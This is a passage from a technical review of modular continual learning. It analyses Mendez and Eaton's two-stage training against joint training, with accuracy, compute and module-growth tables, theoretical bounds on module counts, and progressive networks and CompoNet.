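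If the next task were reading a street sign, those modules might not help. Assimilation would then end with a large error, and accommodation would start with large gradients on the shared modules. In the s·w model, suppose s cannot go above 2. Assimilation on B stops at s = 2, with an error of 1. The first accommodation step of size 0.1 then moves w from 1 to 1.4 and gives A an error of 0.16. Freezing the modules first therefore protects old tasks less when the new task requires larger changes to the modules. When those changes are large, replay, EWC or a new module has to protect the old tasks.

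Waiting to train the modules can also hurt performance on the new task. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) found that training the output layer to completion before the rest of the network was not always best when the pretrained features did not fit the new task. For example, a network pretrained on the large ImageNet photo collection did best on a smaller image set when the output layer was first trained alone for a short time, rather than to completion or not at all.

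Mendez and Eaton's schedules favoured a longer wait, but the two results do not conflict. The fine-tuning experiments measured success only on the new task, while Mendez and Eaton averaged over old and new tasks, so their measure also rewards leaving the modules unchanged.

### Training cost per epoch

Assimilation can take less computation than joint training because it needs no old data and no penalty for changing old weights. Mendez and Eaton derived how the computation grows for fully connected networks. The expressions below omit constant factors. In them, n is the number of training examples in the new task, d the number of input features, h the width of a module, k the number of modules and depths at the start, T the number of tasks, and r the number of stored examples per task.

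| Training | Cost per epoch |
|---|---|
| Assimilation, fixed set of modules | n·h·(h·k² + d) |
| Assimilation with expansion, at most one new module per task | n·h·(h·k·T + d) |
| Joint training, fine-tuning | n·h·(h·k² + d) |
| Joint training, replay | (n + T·r)·h·(h·k² + d) |
| Joint training, EWC | n·h·(T·h²·k + h·k² + d) |

The k² comes from running every module at every depth. Without expansion, the single epoch of accommodation takes as much computation as an epoch of joint training with the same protection method.

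With fine-tuning, assimilation and joint training have the same formula. Freezing the modules avoids only computing their gradients, because the error signal must still pass back through them to reach the mixing weights at earlier depths.

Assimilation saves more computation over joint training with replay when each task has less data. By the twentieth bird task, joint training processes 608 stored examples and about 120 new ones in every epoch, roughly six times as many as assimilation. By the tenth digit task, the 288 stored examples add only 3% to about 9,500 new ones. EWC's extra computation also grows with the number of tasks, because the practical version calculates a separate penalty for each one.

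Expansion can reverse the advantage. Mendez and Eaton describe its worst-case computation as comparable to that of joint training. This is reasonable for the bird tasks, where using 20 modules instead of four would require five times as many layer evaluations per example, while joint training with replay processes six times as many examples.

On CIFAR-100, however, the expanding network ended with about 19 modules, and each task had about 2,000 training images. By the last task, stored examples added only about 30% to the computation for joint training, while the extra modules made each pass through the network take almost five times as much computation. An epoch of assimilation therefore took three to four times as much computation as an epoch of joint training with replay, before counting the second training step that component dropout takes on each batch.

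## Two-stage training compared with joint training

To protect earlier tasks, two-stage training limits changes to the modules, which may make new tasks harder to learn. Mendez and Eaton measured both effects on five image collections, each divided into a sequence of tasks.

| Images | Tasks | Content of each task | Training images per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | two digits | about 9,500 |
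| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 10 | two kinds of garment | about 9,500 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 20 | ten species | about 120 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 20 | five classes | about 2,000 |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 50 | one alphabet, 14 to 55 characters | 224 to 880 |

They compared four kinds of learner:

- The two-stage learner with a fixed set keeps its four starting modules and updates them in one epoch out of 100.
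- The two-stage learner with expansion can also add one module per task.
- The joint learner has the same four modules and the same kind of structure as the fixed set, but it updates both in all 100 epochs.
- The monolithic network has the same layers in one fixed order and updates them in all 100 epochs. Only its input and output maps can differ between tasks.

Mendez and Eaton tested each learner with plain fine-tuning, with EWC and with replay. They also tested two-stage learners that never changed an existing module after the first four tasks. The ten runs of each experiment differed in the order of the tasks, the division of the data and, in most collections, the classes in each task.

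### Final accuracy

With soft layer ordering, the learners had these average accuracies at the end of the sequence, in per cent:

| Protection | Learner | Digits | Clothing | Birds | CIFAR-100 | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Two-stage, expansion | 97.6 | 96.6 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 71.7 |
| Replay | Two-stage, fixed set | 96.5 | 95.9 | 80.6 | 58.7 | 71.2 |
| Replay | Joint | 94.2 | 95.1 | 77.7 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
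| Replay | Monolithic | 91.2 | 93.6 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| EWC | Two-stage, expansion | 97.2 | 96.5 | 73.9 | 77.6 | 71.5 |
| EWC | Two-stage, fixed set | 96.7 | 95.9 | 73.6 | 48.0 | 53.4 |
| EWC | Joint | 66.4 | 69.6 | 65.4 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
| EWC | Monolithic | 66.0 | 68.8 | 50.6 | 36.0 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuning | Two-stage, expansion | 97.3 | 96.4 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tuning | Two-stage, fixed set | 96.5 | 95.9 | 74.5 | 54.8 | 68.9 |
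| Fine-tuning | Joint | 67.4 | 69.2 | 65.1 | 43.9 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuning | Monolithic | 64.4 | 67.0 | 49.1 | 36.6 | 68.9 |
| Frozen modules | Two-stage, expansion | 99.1 | 97.3 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 71.0 |
| Frozen modules | Two-stage, fixed set | 84.1 | 86.3 | 80.1 | 48.8 | 63.0 |

Mendez and Eaton write that all their two-stage learners "outperformed the joint and no-components learners" (the no-components learners are monolithic networks). The averages in their table all support this when learners can add modules, but not all do when the set of modules is fixed. On CIFAR-100 with replay, the fixed set finished at 58.7% and joint training at 65.8%, a gap far larger than the standard errors of about half a point.

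The fixed set also scored lower than joint training on Omniglot with EWC, at 53.4% against 58.6%, but its results varied so much (a standard error of 5.2 points) that this difference could be due to chance. The monolithic network scored 68.8% in the same test, a clearer lead over the fixed set. The earlier workshop paper by Mendez and Eaton makes the same claim, and its table also shows the fixed set scoring lower than joint training in the same two comparisons, at 56.0% against 63.8% and 52.2% against 61.9%.

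With replay, the fixed set led joint training by 0.8 points on clothing and 0.5 on Omniglot, but both differences are within the uncertainty of the averages. It did clearly better than joint training on digits and birds, and clearly worse in one case.

With soft gating, the claim holds for every average. The table omits the birds, which no learner could learn with soft gating, and the monolithic networks, whose results are the same as above.

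| Protection | Learner | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-100 | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Two-stage, expansion | 98.2 | 97.1 | 74.9 | 73.7 |
| Replay | Two-stage, fixed set | 98.0 | 97.0 | 75.9 | 73.9 |
| Replay | Joint | 93.8 | 94.6 | 72.0 | 72.6 |
| EWC | Two-stage, expansion | 98.2 | 97.0 | 76.6 | 73.6 |
| EWC | Two-stage, fixed set | 98.0 | 97.0 | 76.9 | 74.6 |
| EWC | Joint | 68.6 | 69.5 | 49.9 | 63.5 |
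| Fine-tuning | Two-stage, expansion | 98.2 | 97.1 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Fine-tuning | Two-stage, fixed set | 98.0 | 96.9 | 68.2 | 72.1 |
| Fine-tuning | Joint | 67.3 | 66.4 | 51.0 | 65.8 |
| Frozen modules | Two-stage, expansion | 98.4 | 97.0 | 77.2 | 74.0 |
| Frozen modules | Two-stage, fixed set | 94.8 | 96.3 | 77.2 | 74.1 |

The experiments include no multi-task training or independent models, but Meyerson and Miikkulainen's earlier results allow a comparison on Omniglot. Soft ordering with multi-task training reached about 75.9%, and separate networks reached 61.9%. The two-stage learner with soft ordering, expansion and replay fell between them at 71.7%, which suggests that it gained something from earlier alphabets. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies divided the data differently.

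### Forward accuracy and forgetting

Mendez and Eaton also compared accuracy immediately after each task with accuracy at the end. With soft ordering, the fixed set of modules learned new tasks less well than joint training but forgot far less. Méndez Méndez attributes the higher final accuracy mainly to this reduced forgetting, which he says occurred because the modules stayed fixed for most of training. Expanding the set substantially raised accuracy immediately after each task, and forgetting was still lower than in the baselines.

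On CIFAR-100 with replay, the fixed set of modules finished 7.1 points below joint training even though it forgot less. Its forward accuracy must therefore have been more than 7 points lower, which sets a lower bound on the loss of flexibility.

A likely reason is that little of the network could learn during assimilation. The CIFAR-100 networks had no trainable input map. With a fixed set of modules, 99 epochs of training could adjust only 16 mixing weights and an output layer of roughly 1,000 parameters, while the four frozen modules held about 90,000. Expansion also gave each task a trainable module, and final accuracy rose from 58.7% to 77.6%, although the network added almost one module per task.

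With soft gating, forward accuracy was nearly the same for two-stage, joint and monolithic learners, and two-stage training again led to much less forgetting. Mendez and Eaton attribute this to the extra flexibility of the gates. On CIFAR-100, that flexibility came from a large private gating network for each task, which added about 90,000 parameters, as many as all four shared modules together.

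After 20 tasks, the gates held about 20 times as many parameters as the shared modules, and later tasks could not overwrite any of the gates' parameters. In this respect soft gating resembles using independent models, though each prediction still passes through the shared modules. A comparison with independent models of the same size would show how much sharing contributed. With the much smaller gates used for digits and clothing, the fixed set still reached 98.0% and 97.0% with replay.

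In the learning curves for digits and clothing, accuracy on the new task under two-stage training with replay jumped in the epoch that updated the modules, with no noticeable drop on earlier tasks. Under joint and monolithic training, accuracy on early tasks declined as the task sequence went on.

With expansion, later tasks also reached higher accuracy during assimilation than earlier ones. Mendez and Eaton take this as a sign that each round of accommodation made the existing modules more general. But the network had often gained a module by then, which may also have helped.

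### When one linear model is enough

Mendez and Eaton also tested much simpler modules. Each module was a linear model, φᵢ, and each task's structure was four weights, ψᵢ, that combined the modules' outputs into one prediction, Σᵢ ψᵢ(φᵢ·x). The baseline without modules was a single linear model shared by all tasks.

The two-stage learner did best at recognising facial movements in 21 tasks, each covering one movement and one person. It reached 79.0% with every protection method. Joint training reached 78.2% with replay but only 67.9% with fine-tuning, and the single model reached at most 66.4%.

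The single model did much better on the other two data sets. In detecting land mines in radar images from 29 regions, it reached 93.5% with replay, almost the same as two-stage training (93.6%) and better than joint training (90.5%). In predicting exam scores at 139 London schools, it had the lowest error, 10.34 with replay, compared with 10.65 for two-stage training and 11.55 for joint training.

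Mendez and Eaton conclude that the tasks in these two data sets are so similar that one model can fit them all. A private structure for each task then adds little and has to be learned from limited data, with only 11 training examples for some schools. With fine-tuning, joint training had an error of 25.80, which was worse than the 18.01 of a single model without modules. Two-stage training had an error of 10.87.

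### A mixed sequence of 40 tasks

Recombining modules should be more useful when tasks differ more. Mendez and Eaton therefore combined the digit, clothing and bird tasks into one sequence of 40, without telling the learners which collection a task came from. All the learners used the network from the bird experiments, with soft ordering. The last column gives the accuracy on birds when the sequence contained nothing else. These are the results with replay, in per cent:

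| Learner | All 40 tasks | Digits | Clothing | Birds | Birds, separate sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, expansion | 86.5 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Two-stage, fixed set | 82.1 | 99.5 | 97.8 | 65.5 | 80.6 |
| Joint | 72.8 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 47.6 | 77.7 |
| Monolithic | 47.4 | 91.8 | 83.5 | 7.1 | 44.0 |

Almost all of the difference between two-stage and joint training comes from the birds. Mixing the collections lowered accuracy on birds by 15 points with the fixed set and by 30 points with joint training. The monolithic network's final accuracy on birds was below the 10% expected from guessing among ten species.

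This is the strongest result for two-stage training against joint training with replay, and the fixed set alone led by 9.3 points. The sequence was also unusually hard for learners that update shared modules in every epoch. A digit or clothing task has nearly 80 times as many images as a bird task, so it causes nearly 80 times as many updates per epoch. Replay kept only 32 images from each bird task to offset those updates.

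### Objects with shared shapes, colours and positions

Unlike the other collections, Mendez and Eaton's Objects dataset has an obvious set of parts for the modules to learn. Each image shows a circle, triangle or square in one of four colours and one of four quadrants, which gives 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 classes. They divided the classes into 16 tasks of three classes each and ran every experiment 50 times.

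In one version they assigned the classes at random. In the others, they kept every circle, every top-left object or every orange object out of the sequence until the last four or five tasks. These are the final accuracies with soft ordering and replay:

| Learner | Random | Circles last | Top-left last | Orange last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, expansion | 91.8 | 93.4 | 85.9 | 89.4 |
| Two-stage, fixed set | 90.9 | 92.2 | 84.9 | 88.7 |
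| Joint | 89.1 | 92.0 | 83.5 | 87.8 |
| Monolithic | 89.8 | 91.2 | 83.5 | 88.4 |

Both two-stage learners beat the baselines in every version, but only by small margins. The fixed set led the better baseline by 0.2 to 1.4 points, with standard errors of around one point. Mendez and Eaton say the results show that their method can discover the tasks' underlying structure. Accuracy alone cannot establish this, because it does not show whether any module handles shape, colour or position.

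Each task also had its own trained linear map from 28 × 28 colour pixels to 64 units. This map had about 150,000 parameters, while the four shared modules together had fewer than 17,000. The networks may therefore have solved each task mostly with its own map and relied little on the modules, which could explain why the monolithic network did nearly as well.

A separate experiment tested the effect of individual modules by varying the weight on one module at a time. Each task was to draw one image of the digit 4, as in Meyerson and Miikkulainen's earlier test. With two-stage training and replay, each module had a similar effect in the two tasks examined. For example, one module made the lines thinner, with a stronger effect at early depths. Modules from joint training had effects that varied across tasks and depths.

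Two-stage training appears to have produced more reusable modules than joint training, but the evidence is limited to visual inspection of the last two tasks, because joint training had forgotten the earlier digits too badly for comparison. The two-stage learner also updated its modules in only one of every 100 epochs, so either the order of the stages or the small number of updates may have kept the modules consistent.

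### How much depends on the protection method

Averaging the five image collections shows how strongly the advantage of two-stage training depends on the method that protects old tasks. These averages are for soft ordering, in per cent:

| Protection | Monolithic | Joint | Two-stage, fixed set | Two-stage, expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.2 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 81.8 |
| EWC | 58.0 | 60.6 | 73.5 | 83.3 |
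| Replay | 64.7 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 84.5 |
| Epochs per task that update existing modules | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

With fine-tuning, the fixed set led joint training by 16 points. With replay, that lead disappeared, because the fixed set trailed joint training on CIFAR-100 by enough to cancel its gains elsewhere. Expansion still led joint training by about 4 points with replay, and more than half of that lead came from CIFAR-100. With soft gating, replay reduced the fixed set's average lead over joint training from 21 points to 3.

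Replay lowered the monolithic baseline's accuracy on Omniglot from 68.9% to 43.2%, and also lowered its accuracy on birds. Mendez and Eaton do not explain why. Comparing modular networks with the monolithic network with replay may therefore exaggerate the value of modules on these two datasets.

The EWC baseline gave joint training almost no protection against forgetting, and on average it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Mendez and Eaton based the EWC penalty on only 32 examples per task and kept its strength at λ = 0.001 throughout. EWC can do much better, as it did on Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated digits.

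The linear models show how much the setup of EWC can matter. On the school data, joint training with EWC had an error of 23.32 in the workshop paper but 10.73 in the later paper, while two-stage training had an error of 10.55 in both. Two-stage training therefore seems less sensitive to a poor protection method. But its large leads over EWC and fine-tuning are over baselines with little or no working protection, so they are little evidence of how it compares with joint training that protects old tasks well.

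### One epoch of updates against 100

The largest problem with the comparison is that two-stage training may cause less forgetting simply because it updates the shared modules less often. An epoch of a digit task has about 297 batches, so two-stage training with fine-tuning updates the modules about 297 times per task, while joint training updates them about 29,700 times.

The averages partly separate the effect of modules from the effect of the two-stage schedule. The joint learner and the monolithic network both update their shared layers in all 100 epochs, so the difference between their results comes mainly from modules. The fixed set and the joint learner have the same modules but different schedules. With fine-tuning, modules added 4.5 points and the two-stage schedule added another 16.4. With replay, modules added 16 points and the schedule added nothing, though the weak monolithic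 results probably inflate the figure for modules.

Mendez and Eaton did not test a monolithic network that updates its shared layers in only one epoch per task. For example, it could train each task's input and output maps for 99 epochs with the shared layers frozen, then train those layers for one. If this network forgot as little as the two-stage learner, infrequent updates alone would explain the low forgetting. They also did not test a joint learner with as few module updates as the two-stage learner, which would show whether it matters that the structure is learned first.

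The experiment on schedules provides some indirect evidence. It inserted one epoch of module updates after every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 epochs of training the structure. Accuracy generally rose as updates became rarer, which is consistent with the objection. But Méndez Méndez reports that on digits and clothing every schedule beat the baselines, even the most frequent, which updated the modules in at least a third of all epochs. The benefit depended on updating rarely only on birds. Alternating between structure and modules may therefore have some benefit beyond reducing the number of updates, although joint training still made two to three times as many module updates as the most frequent schedule.

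An experiment with small training sets supports the same conclusion. All learners used replay and trained for 1,000 epochs per task, on as few as 16 digit or clothing images or 4 bird images. Two-stage learners updated their modules only every tenth epoch, or about 100 times per task, and still did better than the baselines. The baselines made ten times as many updates here, instead of a hundred times as many, so the objection is weaker but still applies.

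The frozen-module learners never update their modules, so they cannot forget, and their final accuracy equals their forward accuracy. With soft ordering and four frozen modules, accuracy was 84.1% on digits, and a single epoch of updates per task raised it to 96.5%. The same change added about 10 points on clothing and, with replay, on CIFAR-100. Infrequent updates therefore improve the modules as well as limiting forgetting.

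On birds, the frozen modules reached 80.1%, more than joint training with replay. One epoch of fine-tuning per task reduced this to 74.5%, even though each epoch had only about four batches, or roughly 64 updates over the 16 later tasks. With replay, the same schedule gave 80.6%. Updating the modules rarely is therefore not always enough to prevent forgetting, and replay matters even when they change very little.

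With soft gating, the four frozen modules beat joint training with replay on all four collections. On CIFAR-100, they scored 77.2%, which also beat every learner that updated its modules. The timing of module updates cannot explain these results, because the modules stopped changing after the fourth task. Modules from four tasks, combined with a trainable gate for each new task, can therefore be enough to outperform joint training. An equally large private network for each task, without the shared modules, might also have outperformed it.

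## How many modules the networks needed

Expansion produced the largest gain in Mendez and Eaton's main comparison, raising final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 58.7% to 77.6% with soft ordering and replay. The more modules the network added, the less this gain supports reuse. A network that adds a module for nearly every task is close to storing a separate solution for each, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks.

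The networks start with four modules and can add at most one for each task after the fourth, so the maximum number of modules equals the number of tasks. Mendez and Eaton report these average counts with replay. The last two columns are for soft ordering and are calculated from their results.

| Images | Maximum (= tasks) | Soft ordering | Soft gating | Share of possible additions | Change in final accuracy from expansion |
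|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 20% | +1.1 |
| Clothing | 10 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 15% | +0.7 |
| Birds | 20 | 5.9 | no usable result | 12% | −1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 94% | +18.9 |
| Omniglot | 50 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 12% | +0.5 |

On CIFAR-100, soft ordering added about 15 of a possible 16 modules. The protection method made little difference, as networks ended with 17.7 modules under fine-tuning and 19.6 under EWC. On Omniglot, only about five of the 46 tasks that could have added a module did so. Neither network had a trainable input map, so the tasks probably explain the difference. Omniglot's alphabets all consist of pen strokes, while a CIFAR-100 task of five randomly chosen photo classes may need features that the first four tasks did not. Mendez and Eaton did not test this explanation.

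The counts also depend on the 5% rule. On digits, no candidate can pass once accuracy exceeds 95.2%, and the fixed set already averaged 96.5%, so the low count there does not prove that the existing modules supplied everything useful. On CIFAR-100, a candidate had to add only about 3 points to a typical accuracy of 58.7%. The actual gain was much larger, so a considerably stricter rule would probably have kept most of the same modules.

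*Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning* (2022) describes a similar threshold for agents that learn by reward. The threshold sets how much performance the designer will give up to avoid storing one more network, so the number of modules always depends on the designer's choice as well as on the tasks.

### What the soft gating counts leave out

Soft gating seems to need far fewer modules than soft ordering, but its module count excludes the gating networks. On CIFAR-100, it used 4.1 shared modules, plus about 80 layers in its 20 private gating networks. Soft ordering stored 19.1 layers in total, plus a few mixing weights per task.

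The gates are much smaller on digits. The gates for ten tasks hold about 10,400 parameters, equal to 2.5 modules. This brings the total for soft gating to the equivalent of 6.5 modules, still more than the 5.2 for soft ordering. No run with replay added a module on digits, but the network still grew with every task.

How fast newer systems grow also depends on what is counted. In *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2026), the set of positions that tasks modify in a language model grows more slowly than the number of tasks, while the stored experts grow almost linearly.

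### Which modules several tasks used

Mendez and Eaton tested reuse by removing one module at a time from the trained network. A task counts as using a module if its accuracy falls by more than 5% in relative terms when the module is gone. In each run they ranked the modules by the number of tasks that used them, then averaged the runs rank by rank. These are the results with soft ordering and replay:

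| Rank | CIFAR-100, fixed set | CIFAR-100, expansion | Omniglot, fixed set | Omniglot, expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9 | 13.3 | 46.4 | 21.9 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 6.2 | 30.6 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 4.0 | 18.8 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| 5 | | 3.0 | | 6.5 |
| 6 | | 1.8 | | 5.0 |
| 7 | | 1.5 | | 4.2 |
| 8 | | 1.1 | | 3.4 |
| 9 | | 1.0 | | 1.9 |
| 10 to 13 | | 1.0 each | | |
| 14 and 15 | | 0.9 each | | |

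In the fixed sets, each of the four original modules served several tasks, including on digits, clothing and birds, where even the least used module served about three. Mendez and Eaton report that tasks still shared the original modules when the network could expand. They also report that on CIFAR-100, several tasks used the first few added modules, but later additions each served a single task. The table ranks modules by use, not age, so it isn't enough to confirm this difference between early and late additions.

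A count of one means the module was not reused. Because of the 5% rule, nearly every added module will pass the removal test on its own task. About half of the listed CIFAR-100 modules have a count of one. The list includes only ranks that existed in every run, so it omits about four modules per run, each of which served at most one task.

Late modules have fewer tasks they can serve, but this explains only a small part of the pattern. A module added for task 18 can serve only tasks 18, 19 and 20, since the structures of earlier tasks never change. Yet if every added module had served its own task and all later ones, only the module from the last task would have served a single task.

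In the removal test, Mendez and Eaton removed modules from networks that had learned to work with them, and did not retrain the structure afterwards. A large drop in performance shows that the trained network relied on the module for that task, but another module might have done the same job after some retraining.

### When expansion becomes storage of separate solutions

A network would have reached that point if the number of modules grew in step with the number of tasks and each new module served only the task that created it. Expansion on CIFAR-100 comes close to meeting both conditions. On Omniglot, the network added few modules, and all nine in the table served about two tasks or more.

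Even on CIFAR-100, the tasks still shared modules. The counts in the table add up to about 41 module uses over 20 tasks, or about two modules per task. One module served 13 tasks on average, so a typical task seems to have used a widely shared module and one of its own.

This arrangement also takes less storage than independent models. Twenty separate four-layer networks would hold 80 layers, about four times as many as the expanding network. Because the expanding network adds one module of a single layer per task instead of a whole network, that ratio stays near four however many tasks it learns.

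In exchange, the last CIFAR-100 task takes about 19 times as much computation per image as a separate four-layer network would. Without a test of separate networks on the same tasks, we can't tell whether the remaining sharing improved accuracy enough to justify the extra computation.

### Adding modules without changing the old ones

Mendez and Eaton's frozen-module learner, which cannot forget, could also expand, with each new module frozen after its own task. It needs no stored examples and no penalty on weight changes. With soft ordering, it compares with expansion and replay as follows:

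| Images | Frozen: modules | Frozen: accuracy | Replay: modules | Replay: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10.0 | 99.1 | 5.2 | 97.6 |
| Clothing | 8.8 | 97.3 | 4.9 | 96.6 |
| Birds | 6.5 | 78.3 | 5.9 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.1 | 78.4 | 19.1 | 77.6 |
| Omniglot | 10.2 | 71.0 | 9.3 | 71.7 |

On digits, the frozen variant reached the maximum of ten modules in every run. The 5% rule implies that accuracy on each of the six later tasks was at most 95.2% without its new module. When the network could also update its old modules, they improved enough that most tasks no longer needed a new one. Updating old modules could partly substitute for adding new ones here, but adding gave better accuracy.

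Adding modules probably also took less storage than replay. The 4.8 extra modules hold about 20,000 weights, or 80 kilobytes at four bytes each. By the tenth task, replay needs 288 stored images of 784 pixels, or about 226 kilobytes at one byte per pixel. A network with fewer modules can therefore need more storage overall, because the module count leaves out the replay buffer, just as it leaves out the gates.

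On CIFAR-100, both variants added the same number of modules, and updating the old ones didn't help. This fits the evidence that each task there relied heavily on its own module. The drawback of freezing everything is that storage keeps growing. *CoPre-MoE* (2026) objects that in newer systems with one frozen expert per task, storage grows linearly and experts duplicate each other's functions.

### The fewest modules that could suffice

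Recombination could in principle support many tasks with few modules. Suppose a network has k depths and selects exactly one of m modules at each depth. There are m choices at every depth, so there are mᵏ possible orders. If each of T tasks needs a different order, then

mᵏ ≥ T, and therefore m ≥ T^(1/k)

If each task uses a different order of modules, a network with four depths needs at least three modules for 50 tasks, because three modules allow 3^4 = 81 orders and two allow only 16. For 10,000 tasks, it needs at least ten. Mendez and Eaton's networks start with four modules, which allow 256 orders, more than enough to give each task in any of their sequences a different one.

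The networks ended with far more modules than this minimum, which is three for both 20 and 50 tasks. The CIFAR-100 network used 19.1 modules for 20 tasks, and the Omniglot network used 9.3 for 50. If the Omniglot network kept adding modules at the same average rate, it would have about 1,150 after 10,000 tasks, compared with 10,000 if it added one per task.

The comparison is loose because the formula counts hard orders. Soft ordering has continuous mixing weights, so even two modules allow unlimited structures. In both cases, having enough structures does not mean that any of them solves the task. The minimum applies only if one small set of modules can solve every task and the learner finds it.

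A learner can solve its first task perfectly without finding modules that it can reuse for the next one. For example, suppose a network has two modules and can use either one at each of two depths. The first task is to double a number and then add one, and the second is to add one and then double. A doubling module and an adding module would solve both. But training on the first task could just as well produce one module that computes 2x + 1 and another that leaves its input unchanged. These can only be combined to give x, 2x + 1 or 4x + 3, and the second task needs 2x + 2, so the learner has to change a module or add a third.

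Training the first four tasks with random orders makes such fused modules less likely, but it cannot account for what later tasks will need. Mendez and Eaton call it an open problem to design a learner that provably reaches the minimum number of modules, or even one whose number of modules provably grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

### Guarantees of slower growth

*Efficient Representations for Life-Long Learning and Autoencoding* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2014) had already given such a guarantee for a simpler kind of reuse. It studied tasks in which a linear model separates two classes, and assumed that the correct models are all combinations of r hidden features. The learner first tries to solve a new task by combining the models it has stored. If the error is too high, it learns the task from the raw input and stores the result as a new feature.

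This procedure stores at most r features, however many tasks arrive. Each new feature must point in a direction the stored ones do not cover, and an r-dimensional space has room for only r such directions. A thousand tasks built from five hidden features would therefore need at most five stored models. Small errors can invalidate this argument, because two slightly wrong directions that lie close together may span a completely wrong plane. The learner must therefore learn its stored features much more accurately than the tasks themselves, with an error that scales roughly as ε²/r for a target error ε. The proof also requires a well-behaved input distribution, such as a Gaussian.

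Cao, Liu and Vempala (2021), in *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations*, extended the result to nonlinear features and a wider range of data. Their bound is on the order of r² log(log r / ε) features, which again does not depend on the number of tasks. But each task combines the features in a single weighted sum rather than stacking them in different orders, so the result does not settle Mendez and Eaton's problem. Their version for deep networks has no such bound and trains a separate encoder for every task.

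Slow growth can also be an assumption built into the learner. *Continual Learning using a Bayesian Nonparametric Dictionary of Weight Factors* (2020) uses a prior under which task t is expected to add α/t new components. With α = 4, the expected total is about 18 after 50 tasks and 39 after 10,000. These totals follow from the prior, and the tasks may need more components.

Without assumptions about how tasks are related, a general guarantee may be impossible. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, proved that in the worst case, a learner that sees each task once needs memory proportional to the number of tasks, even when one simple rule fits them all. Repeated passes over the sequence sharply reduce this requirement. For 50 tasks and an error of 5%, their theorem requires 28 passes to bring memory close to that for a single task, up to logarithmic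 factors.

Their result does not carry over directly to networks that receive task labels. In the simplified form of their hard case, all examples from the earlier tasks belong to one class and all examples from the last task belong to the other, so a learner that is given the task label could answer without remembering anything else.

*COMET* (Woo, Park and Kim, 2026) gives the newest guarantee. It applies to systems that add at most one expert per task, and add one only when the new data lie beyond a set distance from everything the existing experts cover. The number of experts cannot exceed the number of tasks that meet this condition. The total therefore has a fixed ceiling if all tasks fall within a limited region, but it can grow linearly with the number of tasks if they keep falling outside the regions already covered.

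Woo and colleagues do not prove that their own system meets the condition, because it uses a learned score to choose whether to keep or merge an expert and never computes the distance. In their main experiment, the system kept eight experts after ten image tasks and reached a final accuracy of 88.1%, compared with 87.3% when it kept all ten and 58.4% when it merged everything into one. Some merging therefore did not reduce accuracy, but ten tasks are too few to show whether the number of experts would level off.

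## Frozen modules and a search for the best path

Some modular systems freeze each module once the task that created it is over. Like Mendez and Eaton's frozen-module learners, these systems cannot forget. Freezing also prevents backward transfer, in which later learning improves performance on an old task.

Training a separate model for each task also prevents forgetting, so a frozen modular system is only worth using if it is more accurate or needs less storage. This depends on how well it chooses old modules for each new task.

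### A new column for every task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, make no choice at all and connect each new task to everything learned before. Every task gets a complete new network, called a column, and all earlier columns stay frozen. Each layer of the new column takes input from its own previous layer and from the previous layer of every old column:

h(k, i) = f( W(k, i) · h(k, i−1) + Σ_{j<k} U(k, j, i) · h(j, i−1) )

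Here h(k, i) is the output of layer i in column k, W holds the column's own weights, U holds the lateral connections from old columns, and f sets negative values to zero. Training on task k changes only column k's W and U, and lateral connections run only from old columns to new ones, so learning a new task can't change an old column's output.

Rusu and colleagues tested the design on video games, using reinforcement learning. They measured the average score during training, so fast learning counts as well as a good final score. A single network trained only on the target game counts as 100%. These are the mean results:

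| Learner | Variants of Pong | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, only the output layer trained further | 35 | 41 | 88 |
| Pretrained network, all layers trained further | 181 | 133 | 235 |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134 | 96 | 185 |
| Two columns, the first trained on another game | 209 | 132 | 491 |

The last two rows show that the old column's learned features helped beyond the effect of the extra capacity. The advantage over fine-tuning all layers is less clear. On the mazes, a few very large gains pull up the mean, and the medians are close, at 115% for two columns and 112% for fine-tuning.

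The first row shows the danger of relying on frozen features alone. In the progressive networks too, transfer was worst when the new column depended entirely on the old columns' visual layers, and best when it added visual features of its own.

The drawback is that the number of parameters grows quadratically with the number of tasks, although the number of units grows only linearly. T tasks require T(T − 1)/2 sets of lateral connections, or 45 sets for 10 tasks and 4,950 for 100. Rusu and colleagues found that networks with more columns used a smaller share of their features, so pruning might limit the growth. The network also needs a task label to determine which column's output to use.

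*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) made the growth linear by connecting new modules only to the final outputs of old ones. In its system, CompoNet, a new module averages the actions that the old modules propose, using weights that depend on the current situation, and then adds a correction from a small network of its own. The correction can stay at zero if an old module already solves the task, or override all the old modules if none of them helps.

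Their experiments include a useful control, which fine-tunes one network from task to task and saves a copy after each. The copies cannot forget, and storage grows linearly. These are the average success rates at the end:

| Learner | Robot arm, 20 tasks | Space Invaders, 10 modes | Freeway, 7 modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Saved copies of a fine-tuned network | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
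| CompoNet | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

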